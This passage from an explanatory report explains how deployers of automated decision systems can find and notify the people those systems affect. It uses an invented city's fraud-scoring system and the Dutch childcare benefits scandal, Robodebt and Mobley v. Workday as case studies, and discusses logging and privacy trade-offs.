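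| Look for harms to the public at large | There are none, and no explanation | Companies disclosed the risk type for 2% of social system harms |
| Imagine that a decision takes months longer than planned | Only the applicant seems to suffer | Visa applicants' relatives described the effects of waiting |

The invented city's list of 24 candidates does well on most of these checks. Crossing out the caseworkers and the provider removes only two entries, and outside organisations suggested five. The list does less well on harms to the public at large, where the only entry is "other taxpayers", whom the city later left out. The city should also have considered whether residents will become less honest with other city departments once they learn that the fraud system uses their water readings, though this may be a minor worry.

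These tests catch only familiar kinds of omission. For the rest, the reviewer can ask a second group to draw up its own list without seeing the first. Comparing the two also gives a rough estimate of how many groups are still missing, using a method that ecologists use to count fish:

estimated total = entries on the first list × entries on the second list ÷ entries on both

Suppose a legal advice centre lists 20 groups, 15 of which are also on the city's list of 24. The centre has found 15 ÷ 24, or 62.5%, of the groups the city listed. If it also found 62.5% of the groups the city missed, its 20 groups are 62.5% of the total, so the total is 32. The two lists together contain 24 + 20 − 15 = 29 groups, so about three are missing from both.

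The estimate will usually be too low, because a group that is hard to notice is likely to be missing from both lists. The estimate also depends on both teams grouping people in a similar way. If one list has "tenants" and the other has five kinds of tenant, the reviewer has to reconcile them before counting. Despite these limits, a small overlap between the lists is a clear sign that the search should continue.

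### Whether a longer list protects anyone

The main objection to this checking is that it may add paperwork without making anyone safer. Participants in the Dutch pilots found the process slow and wanted a shorter version. Some organisations needed an assessment before they could use certain algorithms, and Straatman and colleagues worried that these organisations would simply write whatever was required.

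The best evidence for the objection comes from company filings. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research that found companies that warned investors of a cybersecurity risk were once more likely to suffer a breach later. The link weakened after SEC guidance in 2011 led companies to include such warnings whether or not they were particularly exposed. AI warnings may be losing their predictive value too. The share of S&P 500 companies that named AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025, and many of the warnings are generic.

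Companies also rarely revised what they had written after an incident. Only 1% of the 1,901 incidents led to a revision that referred to the technology, product or harm involved. When companies did fix their systems, they usually did so because of outside pressure. Facebook, for example, shut down its face recognition system eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement.

Some evidence does suggest that disclosure can help. Allmendinger and colleagues mention that injuries at American mines fell after their operators had to include safety records in financial filings, and that AI companies reduced differences in error rates between groups after an independent audit made those differences public. CECU describes how Will Tao, an immigration lawyer in Canada, learned from published assessment documents which factors a work permit system uses. Lawyers like Tao had tried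 for years to get this information, with little success.

None of this research tests whether a long list of affected people prevents more harm than a short one, but it does suggest that vague entries are a bigger problem than long lists. A mine's injury record is specific enough for outsiders to check and compare, but they learn almost nothing from a warning that any company could copy. A reviewer should therefore ask what the deployer did differently because of each entry. If the city lists claimants whose hours change every week and then runs the system as planned, the entry has not protected them, although they can cite it when they complain.

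## Correcting the list after launch

A list that passes all these checks is still a forecast. After launch, the deployer finds out who complains, who loses money and which of its routes were wrong. The EU AI Act requires a deployer to update its FRIA if it considers any part out of date. But a deployer may not notice that a group is missing unless it has decided in advance what should trigger a review of the list.

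### What should reopen the list

| Change | Example in the invented city | Who may join the list |
|---|---|---|
| New purpose | The school transport office asks for the fraud scores | Families who claim free bus passes |
| New model | The provider's update gives more weight to gaps between jobs | Seasonal workers |
| New place | A neighbouring town joins the contract | Its claimants, some of whom speak other languages |
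| New data source | The city adds bank records | People who send money to claimants |
| Complaint from someone not on the list | A childminder says three parents stopped paying her after the city suspended their benefits | Childminders and others whom claimants pay |
| Incident elsewhere | Another city finds that its system wrongly flags people who have just moved house | Recent movers |

The city controls most of the first four changes, so it can make the check part of its approval process. For example, nobody should connect the bank records until someone has worked out whom they describe. Model updates are harder to catch because the provider may make them without telling anyone, so the contract should require notice of each update and a short description of what changed.

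A single credible complaint is enough reason to look at a new group, though it doesn't prove that the whole group suffers. To find out, the city could call ten other childminders, which would take an afternoon. It should search incident databases every few months. It should also review the whole list once a year, because slow changes such as rising rents won't show up in complaints or incident databases.

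### How non-users can complain

Many products have a button beside each output for reporting a bad one, but only someone looking at the product can press it. In the city, that means the caseworkers. The childminder has no login and has probably never heard of the scoring system. Even if she found the button, she would have to explain what was wrong with a score, and all she knows is that three families owe her money.

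A complaint channel works better where the consequences reach people. A letter suspending a payment can name the system and give a telephone number, and a delivery robot can carry a number on its side. Landlords and childminders never see the letter, so the city needs to tell their associations about the number too. Food banks and advice centres can pass on complaints from people who are afraid to contact the benefits office themselves.

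The form should ask only what happened, when and where, and whether it happened to anyone else. It should not ask for an account, a case number or the name of the system. Staff can then work out whether the system was involved. People who don't trust the deployer need somewhere else to go, such as an ombudsman. The EU AI Act also lets any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act complain to the market surveillance authority, even if no system has made a decision about them.

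The city should record whether each complainant belongs to a group on its list. If 6 of the first 40 do not, the search before launch was probably too narrow. If all 40 do, the list may be good, or non-users may not know where to complain. To find out which, the city can ask a food bank volunteer to try to complain without help from staff.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards childcare. From 2013 it used a model trained on past applications to score the risk that a new application was incorrect, and officials checked the applications with the highest scores. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020 the country's data protection authority found that using nationality this way was unlawful and discriminatory.

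Officials used the model only to choose whom to check. Much of the damage came afterwards, when they demanded that parents repay a whole year's allowance because of a small mistake or a missing document. Parents often owed tens of thousands of euros, and the authority refused normal payment plans to those it considered fraudulent.

In 2017 the national ombudsman reported on 232 families who had lost their allowance because officials suspected the childminding agency they used and treated its customers as a group. These families were the first victims to get official recognition, and they had not come to the authority's attention through the model. Someone who searched only the model's logs would have missed them, so a deployer looking for the people it has harmed needs to search the whole procedure around the system.

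After an advisory committee reported in 2019, the government offered compensation to about 300 families from that investigation. It then extended the offer to parents in similar investigations, and later to others whom the authority had treated just as harshly. At the end of 2020 it promised each of them at least €30,000. A 2022 law added children and former partners, who had lived with the same debts but had no claim of their own.

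| Group | Compensation | Official figures |
|---|---|---|
| Parents | At least €30,000 | 43,753 recognised by the end of 2025, out of 69,577 who applied |
| Children | €2,000 to €10,000, depending on age | 588 objections to decisions by the end of 2025 |
| Former partners | €10,000 | 221 objections to decisions by the end of 2025 |

The figures come from the Dutch finance ministry's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie Toeslagen* (2026), which also describes schemes for bereaved relatives and for people wronged over other benefits, such as help with rent. The number of recognised parents is now almost 190 times the number of families in the ombudsman's report.

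The government is still adjusting what these groups receive. About 1,700 parents in 45 countries get support abroad, according to a July 2026 letter published by Officiële bekendmakingen. A bill from October would give them the same conditions and deadlines as parents in the Netherlands, Enneking (2026) reports in *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*. A September letter on 1848.nl, *Voortgang Uithuisplaatsingen Kinderopvangtoeslagaffaire (UHP KOT)* (2026), describes separate measures for victims' children whom the authorities took into care.

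**A third of the parents recognised as victims had failed the first test.** Each application went through a quick first test and then a fuller assessment, in which a caseworker studied the records year by year and asked for the parent's own account. About 14,740 parents failed the first test but were recognised after the fuller assessment. The ministry's figures imply that roughly 34,500 people failed the first test and went on to the fuller assessment, so about 43% of them were recognised.

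Another 5,286 applicants gave up after failing the first test. If 43% of them were victims too, about 2,250 people have missed out. The true number is probably lower, because people with weak claims had more reason to give up. Still, a deployer that rejects someone after a quick search of its records should make it easy for them to ask for a longer one.

**Finding people late can raise the cost of compensation.** The fuller assessments awarded 43,674 parents an average of €40,418 each, nearly €1.8 billion in total. That total excludes payments to children and former partners, the cost of clearing debts, and further damages for losses such as ill health. Each parent's award includes €500 for every half year between the start of the trouble and the decision, so a year's delay can add €1,000. For most parents the delay added nothing, because their total did not exceed the €30,000 minimum.

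The government wants to finish the financial side by the end of 2027 but expects to miss that date. Each extra year will cost about €200 million, according to Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026). That is about €4,600 per recognised parent. The foundation that handles most claims for further damages closes about 300 a month but would need to close at least 675, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026).

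The incomplete list of victims was only partly to blame for this. The harm itself was expensive, and a generous minimum payment drew many people who did not qualify. About 25,500 applicants completed the process without being recognized as victims, and 277 objections came from people who had no children or had never received the allowance. But the state secretary responsible told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that officials had designed the operation as they went along and had not foreseen its size. With better records of whom it had treated as a fraudster, and why, the authority could have written to many of the parents years earlier.

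### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme did similar damage with much simpler technology, a calculation called income averaging that used no machine learning. Between 2015 and 2019 the government took a person's yearly income from the tax office, divided it evenly over the year's fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported while on benefits.

Suppose a student earns A$26,000 from July to December, then loses her job and claims benefits from January to June. She truthfully reports no income for those 13 fortnights. Averaging spreads her earnings over all 26 fortnights, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 in each fortnight on benefits. She gets a debt unless she can explain the difference.

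The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million from about 381,000 of them, according to the judge in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026). A tribunal had rejected income averaging, the method used to calculate the debts, in numerous individual cases. Any of those decisions should have made officials ask who else had the same kind of debt, but they kept using the method.

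The first settlement, in 2021, divided about A$112 million among people who had repaid something. The other 52,000 or so people received nothing, although a false debt can cause distress even if the person never pays it. After a public inquiry uncovered new documents, the two sides agreed on a second settlement, which the court approved in June 2026. It adds A$475 million and lets people who paid nothing claim if they can show a loss.

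The second settlement also covers a group the original lawsuit left out, people who developed a psychiatric illness after a debt contributed to the death of someone close to them. Beach asked the lawyers appointed to argue against the settlement whether it omitted any other category, and neither he nor they could think of one. But a child whose living parent went without food to repay a false debt has no claim of their own, whereas children in the Dutch case do.

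The settlement also excludes people who responded to a Robodebt letter with their income details, if the government then used those details to calculate the debt. Beach considered this fair because the government never raised an unlawful debt against them. Five people objected, one on behalf of those who had suffered "pain and anguish" without doing anything wrong. The exclusion is reasonable for compensation, but an assessor should still count these people as affected, because the government sent them the letter under the scheme.

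Most of those left out did not register. The government had their contact details and sent notices by post, email, text message or online inbox, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Even so, only about 34% registered. Beach thought this rate was neither impressively high nor troublingly low, and noted that many of them probably struggle with any kind of bureaucracy. The first settlement had paid people without registration, so some may have expected the same again. Any compensation left at the end goes back to the government, so it has no financial reason to look for people who did not register.

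The government had expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The scheme has instead cost it more than A$2.4 billion, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026).

### Mobley v. Workday

The Australian government knew whom to write to, but Workday says it cannot easily identify the people affected in *Mobley v. Workday*, many of whom do not know that its software scored them.

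Workday provides software that employers use to collect and process job applications. Derek Mobley, who applied for more than 100 jobs through it without success, alleges that its AI discriminates by race, age and disability. In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed the age claim to go forward as a collective action, which people with similar claims can choose to join (*Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, 2025).

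The group consists of people aged 40 or over who have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and "were denied employment recommendations". Under Lin's definition, that phrase covers applicants if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application, the result was something other than a recommendation to hire, and either the employer received that result or Workday rejected the application automatically. An applicant whom an employer ruled out using only its own criteria is not in the group, even if the employer applied those criteria through Workday.

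No applicant could check these conditions alone, because applicants know only that they were rejected, and their scores are in records that Workday stores for the employer. Workday said its contracts barred it from looking at applicants' data, but the contracts make an exception for court orders. Workday could see which employers had switched on AI features and, with an employer's consent, what score an applicant had received. It had no reliable record of applicants' ages, so Lin suggested using clues such as graduation year.

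Workday also objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period, so a notice could invite hundreds of millions of claims. Lin replied that a company is not excused from notifying people just because it may have harmed a great many of them. She preferred individual notices and regarded social media as a fallback.

The fallback won. Under the court's *Order re Opt-In Plan* (2025), the plaintiffs paid for social media advertisements, and Workday did not have to show a notice on its own platform. The process had three stages:

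1. Applicants filled in an online form listing the employers they had applied to through Workday. They did not need to know whether AI had scored them.
2. An outside administrator compared their answers with a confidential list of employers that had used the AI features, and told those with a match that they could join.
3. The parties then asked the employers what the AI had concluded about each person.

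This was a sensible way to reach people who didn't know they had a score, but joining could be difficult for them. Someone who had applied for 200 jobs over five years might not remember them all, or know which employers used Workday. Those employers would also learn the name of anyone who joined, which might deter people still looking for work. However, if Workday's list of employers turned out to be incomplete, the plan required the company to pay for the administrator to check the rejected forms again.

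The group had already grown once, in July 2025, when Judge Lin included people scored by HiredScore, a product Workday had acquired after the lawsuit began. Workday had wanted to exclude them, HR Dive reports. An assessor should treat an acquisition like that as a new model and review the list again.

More than 15,000 people joined by the deadline in March 2026. On 10 November, Workday asked Lin to break up the collective, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored the overwhelming majority of them, and that the data obtained for the case do not include age. It also opposes a separate request for classes based on race, sex, age and disability, which it says would cover millions of applicants. Lin will hear both matters on 9 March 2027 and has not decided whether the software discriminates.

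Workday also points to the plaintiffs' statements, which describe the same rejections and unanswered applications from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features made no difference. People join such a lawsuit because employers turned them down, so their statements can't show whether employers with the features rejected older applicants more often.

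The missing evidence is a stronger legal point in Workday's favour, because the plaintiffs have to show that the AI did not recommend them, but it is a poor reason to think that few people were affected. If even one million applicants met Lin's definition, the 15,000 would be 1.5% of them.

### Records for finding people later

These cases suggest that a deployer should log the model version, date and main inputs for each output while its system is running. Suppose the city learns that one version of its model gave overly high scores to people with irregular wages from March to June. With those logs, it can write to just the 1,500 households concerned. If it kept only the current scores, it has to write to all 60,000, and most of those letters will worry people for no reason.

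| Record | Later use | Privacy limit |
|---|---|---|
| Case number, date, score and model version | Find everyone scored while a fault existed | Keep names in a separate file |
| The threshold and what staff did next | Separate people who lost money from people who only had a score | Record the action, not gossip from the case file |
| Who received the output | Warn other departments or companies about an error | Record the recipient, not a second copy of the file |
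| Age band, language and similar traits | Check whether a fault affected one group more than others | Keep them where caseworkers cannot see them |
| Date and address of each home visit | Confirm a complaint from a lodger or neighbour | Do not collect neighbours' names |

Such logs can also do harm. The Dutch tax authority kept a list of about 270,000 people it linked to possible fraud and didn't tell them they were on it. The data protection authority fined it €3.7 million over the list in 2022. A city that stores every old fraud score could end up with a similar list. An official who sees that a woman had a high score three years ago may treat her new claim with suspicion, even if the score was wrong.

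Deleting everything quickly would prevent that, but it would also protect the deployer from claims by the people it had harmed. The EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, which is much too short for cases like these. Dutch parents were still gaining recognition in 2025 for decisions made more than ten years earlier, and the second Robodebt settlement came almost seven years after the scheme ended.

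The better compromise is to keep the records for as long as someone could still bring a claim, but make them hard to use for anything else. The city can replace names with codes and give the key that links them to an outside body, much as the court in *Mobley* used an administrator to keep applicants' and employers' information confidential. Caseworkers would have no access, and the outside body would release names only to notify people, correct an error or handle a claim. Once the time for claims has passed, the city can delete the key and keep the totals.

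Sensitive traits are the hardest data to decide whether to record. Using nationality made the Dutch model discriminatory, but without data on nationality nobody could have measured how much worse it treated foreigners. In *Mobley*, the lack of age data now helps the company accused of age discrimination. A broad category is often enough, so the city could store "40 or over" instead of a date of birth.

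Nobody should build a register of non-users just in case they need to be notified later. For example, a neighbour questioned by a fraud investigator has more to lose from appearing in a fraud database than from not receiving a notification letter. If she complains, the date and address of the visit are enough to confirm her account.
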